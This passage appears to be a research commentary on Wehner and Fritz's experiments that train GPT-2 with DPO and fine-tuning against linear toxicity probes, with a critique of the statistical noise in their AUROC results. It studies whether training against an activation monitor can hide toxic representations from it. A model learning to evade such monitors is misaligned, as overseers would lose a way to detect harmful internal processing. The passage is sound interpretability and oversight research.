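
All three versions lowered toxicity, but linear probes could still detect what was left, especially after training against probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe scores rewards keeping the features that the probe uses, since these features separate preferred from rejected responses. This explanation is speculative, and the results are noisy. They come from one training run, and with 100 test prompts, a 14% toxicity rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 responses, the 0.770 in the first row is based on only 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of nearly 0.09.

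They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments while penalising activations that a probe classified as toxic. The toxicity rate rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. After training with the penalty, new probes still detected toxicity with AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973, so the penalty didn't hide toxicity from linear probes either.

These results make it less likely that the remaining toxicity is mainly encoded non-linearly, at least after this kind of training. The old probes worked about as well as the new ones after DPO, which suggests that the remaining toxicity still lies largely along directions that existed before DPO. This fits the finding that DPO bypasses GPT-2's toxic vectors without deleting them. Projection may be different because it removes directions outright.

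The probes may also mainly detect abusive words the model has already written, because they use activations averaged over the whole response. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether training against probes removes the toxic processing or only stops it from reaching the output. Probing the activation just before the first abusive word would come closer to answering this.
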